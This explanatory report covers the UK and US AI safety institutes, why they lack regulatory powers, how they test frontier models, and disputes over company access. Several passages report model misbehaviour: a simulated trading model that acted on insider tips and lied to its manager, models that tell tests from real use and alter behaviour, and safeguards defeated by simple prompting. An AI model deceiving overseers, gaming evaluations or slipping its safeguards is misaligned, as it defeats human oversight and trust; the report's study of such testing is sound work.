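# The UK and US AI safety institutes: science bodies without regulatory powers, and their renaming since 2025

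## What an AI safety institute is and why it was given no power to regulate

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence systems, works on better ways to test them, and tells the rest of government what it finds. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) described these three as a first wave, all with technical staff inside government, a remit confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. By October 2024 they counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies, though not all were of the same type. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, works on evaluations but also regulates the whole European AI market.

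Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. Because the abbreviations overlap, this report uses "the UK institute" for the British body under either name, "the US institute" for the American body until June 2025, and "the US centre" for the American body after that.

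Neither government gave its institute the power to demand a model from a company or to delay a release. The reasons are easier to understand once you know what the testing involves.

### What testers do, and what they need from a company

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, refers to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one now. Laws need a more stable definition, so drafters have used proxies such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order set one of 10^26. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*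 (2024), a position paper from a British think tank and academic co-authors, called such thresholds an imperfect proxy for risk and "frontier AI" itself a poorly defined term.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the UK institute's work in its first year. The easiest kind to run is a set of questions, on chemistry for example, which a second AI model marks against a rubric written by human experts. Testers also turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools, then give it a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In other tests, experts talk to the model and try to get its help with, for example, the stages of a particular crime. The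 most laborious kind is an uplift study, which compares people attempting a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report, while the full expert work can take several weeks. The institute planned to start with the quick tests and move on to more intensive ones when a result looked worrying.

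A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers asked in the wrong way, or that a safeguard blocked an answer the model could have given. Testers therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means trying to draw out the best performance a determined user could get. They reword prompts, retrain the model on relevant material, add tools and break the safeguards. Even so, the UK institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the limit of a model's abilities.

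How closely testers can examine a model depends on the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a company can grant to varying degrees: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With "black-box" access, a tester types in questions and reads the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data. "White-box" access gives a full view of the model's internal workings. The UK institute wants access around the middle of this range, with a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, a way to turn the safeguards on and off, and a way to retrain the model.

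Information helps testers decide where to look and judge whether their results are plausible. It ranges from full internal reports to a bare assurance, such as the one OpenAI gave METR, an American nonprofit tester, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

In practice, testers get far less time than is recommended. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed, so they find the obvious problems but may miss others.

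Companies have reasons to limit pre-deployment access, which is permission to examine a model before its public release. Outsiders can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, a leaked record of how testers broke the safeguards would help attackers, and every outside team takes up staff time in the weeks before a launch. Access is therefore awkward to give when it is most useful.

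### A drug regulator and a science body

A drug company cannot certify its own product as safe and effective, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out, whereas safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. Government testing only partly changes this, because the company still decides whether to allow it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has four powers that neither institute received.

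| Power | The FDA, for a new drug | The UK institute and the US institute, for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Compel information | The company must submit its trial data, and inspectors can enter its factories | Companies share models and data by voluntary agreement |
| Set binding rules | The agency sets legal requirements for trials, manufacture and labelling | The institutes publish methods and guidance that nobody has to follow |
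| Punish | The agency can seek seizures, injunctions and prosecutions through the courts | None |
| Stop a release | The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it | None |

The bottom row shows the most important difference. A manufacturer can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and because delay costs the manufacturer money, it has a strong incentive to answer the FDA's questions. AI developers can release a new model whenever they choose, even if the institute hasn't finished testing it. The UK government acknowledged this from the start in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which says that the institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions.

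A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it, so that a minister or president cannot abolish or redirect it alone. The UK institute has neither a statutory footing nor power over companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a survey of strains in AI governance, notes that the institute has no legislative basis and depends on the laboratories' cooperation for access. But a country can give a body one without the other. The Tony Blair Institute gave the example of Britain's National Data Guardian, whose independence from the health department rests on statute but who only issues guidance.

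### Why governments left the powers out

The institutes were given no power to regulate partly so that they could start work quickly. A small team of specialists can begin testing without the statute, lawyers and form of appeal that an agency needs if it can punish companies. Araujo and colleagues think that avoiding regulatory powers spared the institutes the procedure and political complications of regulating such an economically important field.

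Given the state of the science, a regulator would also have had little to enforce. A rule against dangerous models needs a threshold for danger and a test that shows whether a model crosses it. The UK institute judged its field too young for that and said independent evaluations could not yet serve as certification. The Tony Blair Institute also pointed out that most AI development happens outside Britain, so keeping a model out of the British market alone would do little for anyone's safety.

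The same position paper also urged that the institute stay out of regulation to keep its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. It compared the institute to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency that houses the US centre and has long worked with industry without regulating it. The paper's contributors included academics and independent policy researchers, but also staff of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, which a frontier AI regulator would regulate. Those companies' involvement does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to examine it closely. The argument is partly circular. A tester needs a company's goodwill mainly because it cannot compel the company, whereas a regulator such as the FDA has legal powers and does not need that goodwill.

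A narrower argument for giving the institute no regulatory powers still holds. The UK institute says it needs, among other things, regular technical discussions with the people at a company who know its model best. It is far easier to legally require a company to hand over documents than to require its engineers to be helpful in those discussions.

The institutes were never quite as powerless as they appear in the table. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status helped the institutes negotiate access because companies risked stronger enforcement if they did not cooperate voluntarily. If that is right, the institutes' influence came partly from the prospect of future laws, and companies that stopped expecting such laws would have less reason to grant access.

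### The readiness argument

A separate argument, about readiness, explains why people who disagree about almost everything else in AI would agree to pay for such a body.

Well-informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think it may soon escape human control or give amateurs access to terrible weapons. Others expect it to be about as disruptive as electricity or the internet, but manageable. The available evidence has not resolved the disagreement, and governments still have to decide what to do.

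If the people who are alarmed about AI turn out to be right, or half right, and an emergency comes, the government will want people who can examine the model, tests that work, secure computers to run them on, and contacts inside the company. It cannot buy these in a week. The UK institute writes, reviews and approves its test plans, and even drafts of its reports, before a model arrives, because there is no time afterwards. It also repeats its tests to track changes, whereas a government that starts testing in the middle of a crisis has no earlier results to compare with.

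Staff and knowledge cost little compared with the harm they might help avert, and funding them commits nobody to a particular rule. People who doubt the danger can therefore support the institute as insurance, while those who are sure of it can support it as a bare minimum. This is a readiness mandate, a duty to build what a government would need to act later, without the power to act now. Defence planners reason similarly when they buy capabilities that would be useful against many possible enemies instead of betting on one, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies their method to AI. The AI Security Institute made a similar case for itself on its first anniversary, while still under its old name, arguing that if people worry that models might aid cyberattacks or resist human control, "then let's measure that risk".

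Two publications from April 2025 present opposing views of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as a potentially superintelligent entity. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then quickly becomes far more capable than humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses why a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find.

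*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, lists what Kapoor and Narayanan agree on with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The two sides remained far apart on the future. The *AI 2027* side gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people do, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. But they agree that governments "must build capacity to track and understand developments in the AI industry". Both sides think governments can help by evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake, and by organising defences that someone other than an AI company has to put in place. They also agree that governments should watch for rapid capability gains that a company keeps secret. One side expects such gains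 and the other doubts them, but both think secrecy would make them dangerous.

This is good evidence that the readiness argument can persuade people with very different forecasts, though these were only a handful of researchers who had chosen to write together. It is weaker evidence for leaving an institute without powers. The same essay says that the law, or some other authority, should require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures, and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during training and when it ends. These researchers therefore agreed on measures that neither institute could insist on, since both relied on developers' voluntary cooperation.

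A year later, sceptics of rapid AI-driven change still wanted evidence of what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. But they plan to test regularly whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, to get early warning in case their model of progress is wrong.

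### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, apart from a rough resemblance between the institute's cost and the AI Security Institute's stated funding of £66 million a year. Suppose that being prepared would save £100 billion if an AI disaster came, and that an institute costs £60 million a year. It is worth paying for if

yearly chance of disaster × £100 billion > £60 million.

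If a worried official puts the chance at 10% a year, the expected saving is £10 billion, and if a sceptical colleague puts it at 0.1%, the saving is still £100 million. Both figures exceed £60 million, so both officials would fund the institute even though they disagree about the risk.

Suppose a rule would bring the same benefit but cost the economy £2 billion a year. The worried official, who expects £10 billion of benefit, would still accept it, but the sceptic, who expects £100 million, would refuse. The break-even chance is 0.06% for the institute and 2% for the rule, so anyone whose estimate falls between the two will want the institute but not the rule.

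The institute's low cost does not persuade everyone. For someone who puts the yearly chance at 0.01%, the expected saving is £10 million, which is less than even the institute costs.

The sum also assumes that the government uses what the institute learns. If there is only an even chance of that, because ministers hesitate or have no legal means to act in time, the expected savings halve. This barely affects the worried official's case, but the sceptic's £100 million becomes £50 million, less than the institute costs. The coalition behind a body without powers therefore depends partly on somebody else having powers and being willing to use them.

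### False reassurance, and regulation by the back door

People who take the danger seriously can object that weak testing gives false reassurance. A company lets the government in for a few days, the testers find nothing alarming, and the public hears that the government has checked the model. Limited access makes testers more likely to miss dangers. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, credits the UK institute with a level of access before release that no other independent body has achieved, but warns that closeness to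 industry risks capture and weakens the will to enforce. It concludes that the institutes "cannot compel the access or the action that the most serious scenarios require".

The usual reply is that the institutes, as the UK one itself says, do not certify anything. The UK institute describes its tests as a check on companies' claims and a way to keep government informed. In a country with no regulator, the alternative to an imperfect outside test is the company's word alone. That comparison seems sound to me, but a minister or a journalist may still read a test result as certification, even if a technical document says it isn't.

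The reply is much stronger when the published result includes how long the testers had, what access they got and what they could not examine.

The opposite complaint comes from people who fear regulation more than AI. They argue that an institute that hires specialists who worry about AI, pays them to look for dangers, and gives them access to ministers will eventually find a reason for rules. Supporters of the institutes have been open about that possibility. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that a better understanding of the risks would "inform our regulatory framework". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues in general terms that rules for gathering information "lay the foundation for more informed debates and decision-making".

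Test results can also be used to argue against new rules. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute cited the UK institute's own results when it concluded that the frontier systems of the day posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks, and that these did not justify a restrictive approach. A government without technical staff may still regulate after a scare, but with less understanding of what it is doing. The worry about incentives remains, because few organisations volunteer findings that their subject matters less than people thought. Separating monitoring from enforcement helps. In the same paper, the Tony Blair Institute proposed that the safety institute monitor companies and report on them publicly, and that penalties be left to ministers or to a regulator with its own mandate.

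## Britain builds a testing body, 2023 to 2024

The UK institute started as a taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. They modelled it on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce and wanted it to have the same agility and delegated authority, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, became chair in June. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), only one was a frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join.

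Hiring more people was the hardest part of the job. The taskforce complained, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, that pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply and that the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. It still recruited people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety nonprofits. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post.

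The taskforce measured its strength in combined years of experience at the frontier of AI. According to Hogarth (2023), this total rose from 50 years in September to 150 by the end of October. In February 2024 the institute reported two dozen researchers with a combined 165 years of experience, an average of about seven years each. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers.

The taskforce was legally an ordinary part of the ministry, though Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". The ministry's most senior official answered for the taskforce's spending, the usual Treasury controls applied, and Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Oliver Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, became director. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and AI researchers such as Yoshua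 Bengio. These connections helped the taskforce move quickly but also tied it closely to the ministers then in office.

In December 2023, MPs asked about the conflicts of interest that experts from a small industry bring with them. Hogarth was unpaid and had agreed to sell his holdings in the companies concerned at their value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from the role. But the department did not plan to publish a special register of its team's interests. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the Labour MP Rebecca Long-Bailey suggested that the committee would have to take officials' word for it. The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, replied that this was how the process usually worked in government.

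### The original remit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. The government launched it on 2 November, the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's research team moved into the institute. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's AI industry, stayed with the department.

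The UK government promised in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to fund it every year until the end of the decade at the taskforce's 2024–25 level, provided the institute continued to show it needed the money. The institute also got priority access to the government's new supercomputers.

The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It had three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Competition law and worries about trade secrets can stop AI companies from telling one another about safety problems, and the government thought a public body could act as a go-between. The institute also supplied the secretariat for Bengio's international report on AI risk.

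The founding paper lists four areas for early tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning help that a model could give to criminals or hostile states, for example with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or disinformation.
- **Societal impacts**, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers, discrimination and damage to trust in democratic institutions.
- **System safety and security**, or how easily someone could break a model's safeguards or steal the model.
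- **Loss of control**, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

The remit was broad and included both AI safety and AI security. The government defined AI safety as covering deliberate and accidental harms to anyone from a single person to the whole world. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack. In 2025, the government dropped bias, which fell under the second area on the list, from the institute's work.

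According to the paper, the institute "is not a regulator" and would not decide what the government's regulation should be, and its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests. But the tools ministers said it might build included methods for checking whether a company had complied with British or foreign regulations.

### Why ministers did not legislate

Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies building it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave a practical reason for this in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, writing that such tests require very sensitive knowledge and could create legal trouble for private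 testers.

Sunak nonetheless refused to "rush to regulate". He favoured innovation on principle and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology nobody yet fully understood.

Donelan also told the Commons science committee in December that the next generation of models would arrive within six months, while an act of Parliament takes about a year. She said the EU's new AI Office would need two or three years to become fully functional, whereas the institute could start testing at once. She argued that a single AI regulator would duplicate the work of existing ones, since AI is used in every sector, but accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

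The committee's chair, Greg Clark, a Conservative like Donelan, was not satisfied. In its March 2023 white paper, the government had said it expected to legislate to make existing regulators take account of its AI principles. Clark asked how a one-clause bill to that effect could stifle innovation. Donelan answered that it would be peculiar to legislate on only that aspect of AI.

Ministers had good reason not to ban dangerous capabilities, because nobody could yet define them well. But an act could have required companies to report large training runs or submit models for testing without settling how dangerous the models were, and ministers would have learned more about them. Donelan was right that a law could not have been ready for the models due in early 2024, but a bill introduced that winter would have been ready for the next ones.

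Business liked the decision. The CBI (2023), Britain's main employers' group, welcomed Sunak's promise not to rush. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and senior executives of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft praised the new institute in statements attached to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Their support is not surprising, since the institute had no power to stop them. The head of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology firms, went a little further and described the institute as part of "building the regulatory capacity" to keep up with innovation.

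Labour, then in opposition, wanted binding rules. On the day of the launch it promised to require companies to report before training models above a certain capability level and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). A week later its front bench told the Commons that all the summit's commitments were voluntary, "and that creates problems", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records. Sunak had already told reporters, "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster", according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world says Sunak*.

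Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. She praised the testing commitments but warned that governments risked entrenching the dominance of a few private companies, as reported in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

### What the companies promised at Bletchley

Sunak told the summit that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

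The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much softer. It is a chair's statement covering ten governments, the European Union and companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice, and acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after release. The statement contains no promise by a named company to give a named institute a particular model, and it sets no deadline or level of access.

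The statement also leaves unclear which government should do the testing. It gives governments a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", and most of the developers are American. It also preserves the responsibilities of countries where a model is only used, but an American company could fairly have read the text as giving the US government priority.

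British ministers described a firmer commitment, telling the UK Parliament that companies at the summit had committed to letting the institute test their frontier models before release. Executives may have said more at the summit than they put in writing. The institute's founding paper, published the same day, is more cautious. Companies had earlier pledged priority access to the taskforce, and the paper says the government would "seek" the same for the institute.

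### The first tests

The institute presented its first work at the summit, as demonstrations for politicians and officials. In a paper the following February, the AI Safety Institute (2024) stressed that the demonstrations were not meant as robust research.

The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The institute also worked with the company Faculty AI to try to get past models' safeguards. Basic prompting worked immediately, more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and sometimes a harmful request did not trigger the safeguards at all.

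In another study, with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts judged how well a model did each of the separate tasks in a cyberattack. The study concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of these tasks. But it had no comparison group working without a model, so it could not show how much difference the help made.

The programme included work on societal harms. In one test, a model gave career advice to fictional teenagers. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, and 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent. To demonstrate loss of control, Apollo Research, a British testing group, had a model manage a pretend share portfolio under pressure to make money. The model acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager afterwards. The institute warned that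 this was a single simulated example and did not show how often models would do such things in real use.

By February the institute had a plan for regular testing with question sets, expert probing, agent tasks and uplift studies, methods it later described in its lessons from the first year. It had already narrowed the founding paper's long list, and its misuse team would concentrate on chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. It could not test every new model, so it chose those it thought most likely to be dangerous, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

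The AI Safety Institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, just before a second summit, in Seoul. In April it had tested models that were already public, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards. Hogarth wrote in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the models could supply knowledge with both harmful and good uses in some fields but struggled in others, and that even basic tricks could defeat their safeguards. The institute did not name the models, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards were weakest.

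The institute had said that it would publish only some of its results. It kept its detailed methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, and it withheld commercial secrets and anything that touched national security. Parliament got no special access. A minister explained in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the institute reported to the technology secretary and would give Parliament its findings "where it is appropriate to do so". There are good reasons to hide the details of a biological weapons test, but they do not obviously justify withholding the name of a chatbot that anyone can use.

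The institute was much more open with its tools. On 10 May it released Inspect, a free software library for building and running evaluations. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* presented it as a way for many kinds of groups to develop their own tests. Within six months other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using Inspect, and the institute then released dozens of ready-made evaluations to run on it. A body that cannot set binding standards can still influence how others test if its software is good enough, and Inspect did not depend on any company's permission.

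### The dispute over early access

On 17 April 2024 Clark asked Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had access to the new models leading developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed any model at its request. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after release, but that she could not say which ones because this was "highly commercially sensitive information". On changes, she said only that the government expected "relevant action" where testers found risks. The exchange is in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024).

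Politico then reported that most of the companies had not kept their promises. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that had worked with the taskforce, relayed the story in its newsletter. According to the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, and only London-based Google DeepMind had shared any. The newsletter singled out Anthropic's Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model then publicly available.

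The institute gave a more positive account. It had begun pre-deployment testing with companies "such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind", according to *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary of the institute's report by the trade association techUK. In May, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies". His only concrete example was an unnamed frontier model, which the institute had tested before its release and which the chancellor had mentioned in the spring Budget.

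These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one early test of a Google model would make both Donelan's answer and most of Politico's story true. Anthropic's role is less clear. It may have given access to some other model, or given it too late to count, and nothing the government published settles the question.

In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing team" but called its reported trouble getting access to models, "if accurate, a major concern". Computer Weekly reported that the committee told the government to confirm which models the institute had tested and to name any it had been unable to get, with the reasons.

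The Labour government that took office in July replied that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Another firm, Wiggin, noted that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with developers for tests before and after release, so the summit had evidently not settled the terms. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, nevertheless told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary arrangement was "working", while promising to make such agreements legally binding, according to a report carried by Slashdot, *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*.

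This secrecy undermined the voluntary arrangement it was supposed to protect, because the government could not fine a company for breaking a promise and, by keeping the list of tested models private, gave up the chance to embarrass it. Ministers may have judged that companies would share more if their cooperation was not tracked publicly, which is plausible, and access seems to have improved. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute had evaluated 16 models, some jointly with the Americans, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. They did not say how many of the 16 it had seen before release. When an MP asked in January 2026 about early access to the latest models from four companies, a minister still declined to give "a running commentary" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

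### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, thought that better access would not be enough. Its researchers had interviewed dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in fields such as pharmaceuticals. *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, argues that tests like the UK AI Safety Institute's can explore a model's capabilities but cannot show that the model is safe.

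Part of the argument is that a company can train a model on the test questions or choose tests that make the model look good. Small changes to a product can also alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, so a result for one version may not hold for the version people end up using. A government tester is therefore open to what the researchers called a "bait-and-switch".

Their most basic objection was that safety depends on where and how people use a system. A regulator can test a car engine with a fair idea of the conditions it will run in. A general-purpose model might end up in a homework app or a benefits office, and a laboratory test of the model alone cannot show how claimants or caseworkers will respond to it.

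The researchers also criticised the voluntary arrangement. They repeated the reports that three of four major developers had withheld early access, apparently relying on the same press coverage rather than independent evidence. They wrote that even when a company cooperated, testers usually got only "black-box" access, with no view of the training data.

They proposed that the institute work with sector regulators to test AI products in the settings where people use them, perhaps starting with systems the government itself was trying out. They also proposed that Parliament give the institute and those regulators power to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block releases that looked too dangerous. They expected this to be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested a levy on industry might have to pay for it.

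The institute conceded much of this in its own publications. It had already written in February that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments" and that it was only "a secondary check". Three days after the critique appeared, Hogarth wrote that many risks would come from "the deployment of the model in a given context", and announced a programme on how well society could withstand them. In November, Ilott and Leung repeated that the tests were not "government safety certificates".

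The main disagreement was over whether such testing is worth much without the power to act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that a testing regime "is only meaningful" when the law lets someone refuse approval. That goes too far, because testers needed no legal power to discover that simple prompts could defeat models' safeguards, and the finding was useful to ministers and companies. Ilott and Leung likewise defended the tests as a basis for governments to decide "if, when and how to intervene".

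There is also some tension within the critique, because a regulator will often struggle to justify blocking a model if current tests cannot show that a model is safe. The researchers answered that powers have to come first, because companies will shape the tests to suit themselves until a regulator can insist on better ones. Drug regulation gives this some support, since drug companies have to produce the evidence that the regulator asks for. The institute had moved some way towards that view by the end of its first year. Ilott and Leung called the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed.

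## The United States puts its institute inside a standards agency, 2023 to early 2025

The United States gave the job to an existing agency, whereas Britain built its institute as a new team inside a ministry. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that NIST, its measurement agency, would set up an AI Safety Institute to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments for researchers to study emerging risks.

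### An agency that measures and does not punish

NIST dates from 1901. It keeps official time and sells reference materials. A steelmaker, for example, can buy a piece of alloy whose composition NIST has certified and use it to check its instruments. NIST also publishes guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity, and many companies follow it voluntarily.

Companies trust NIST partly because it cannot fine them for the faults their engineers report. They also need what NIST produces, because buyers and sellers have fewer disputes when they measure things the same way, and they have a say in the guidance while NIST is writing it. NIST had already taken this approach to AI in January 2023, when it released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations managing the risks of their AI systems. The new institute would support the framework's use, according to NIST (2023).

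This approach has drawbacks. A standard that companies help write will rarely require much more than they are willing to do, and a company that dislikes the result can ignore it. NIST's methods also work best on things people already know how to measure, and there is no certified reference sample of a dangerous model to compare other models against.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the institute would build on NIST's "long history of developing standards". A speech at the institute's first workshop, published by NIST (2023), described the administration's approach as combining "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and the ability to evaluate models. Placing the institute inside NIST was also convenient, because a president can give new tasks to an existing agency without waiting for Congress.

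### Compulsory reporting, in another office

President Biden tried to impose requirements on AI companies, but he gave that job to a different part of the Commerce Department from the standards agency. The order he signed on 30 October 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), covers the two agencies' tasks in separate sections.

Section 4.1 required the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to produce guidelines within 270 days on safe development, the evaluation of harmful capabilities, and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). Section 4.2 gave the secretary 90 days to start requiring information from companies. Neither section mentions an AI safety institute, which the department announced two days later.

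The reporting duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department settled on a better definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

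The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. It allows the president to demand information by regulation or subpoena and to inspect a company's records. The department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is better known for export controls.

BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). Under the draft rule (Federal Register, 2024), companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. The legal basis was a law about industrial supply, which is an awkward fit for a chatbot's biology tests. BIS argued that arms makers would need reliable models and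 that the country had to prepare for enemies who used AI.

By late 2024, NIST was testing models but could not demand companies' own test results. That power belonged to another office in the department, which did no testing. Neither could stop a release. The division probably helped NIST, since companies might have been more guarded with testers who could also issue subpoenas.

The two efforts overlapped at one point. The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", so NIST's voluntary guidance would have shaped a compulsory report. This matters for the later argument in Congress over whether the institute was a first step towards regulation.

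The compulsory part of the order was no more secure than the institute, though it looked stronger. BIS's rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (date from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### Staff, partners and a strategy

In February 2024 Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, who had coordinated NIST's work on AI standards, as chief technology officer (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In April she added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety (NIST). Christiano had helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback and was well known for worrying that advanced AI might escape human control.

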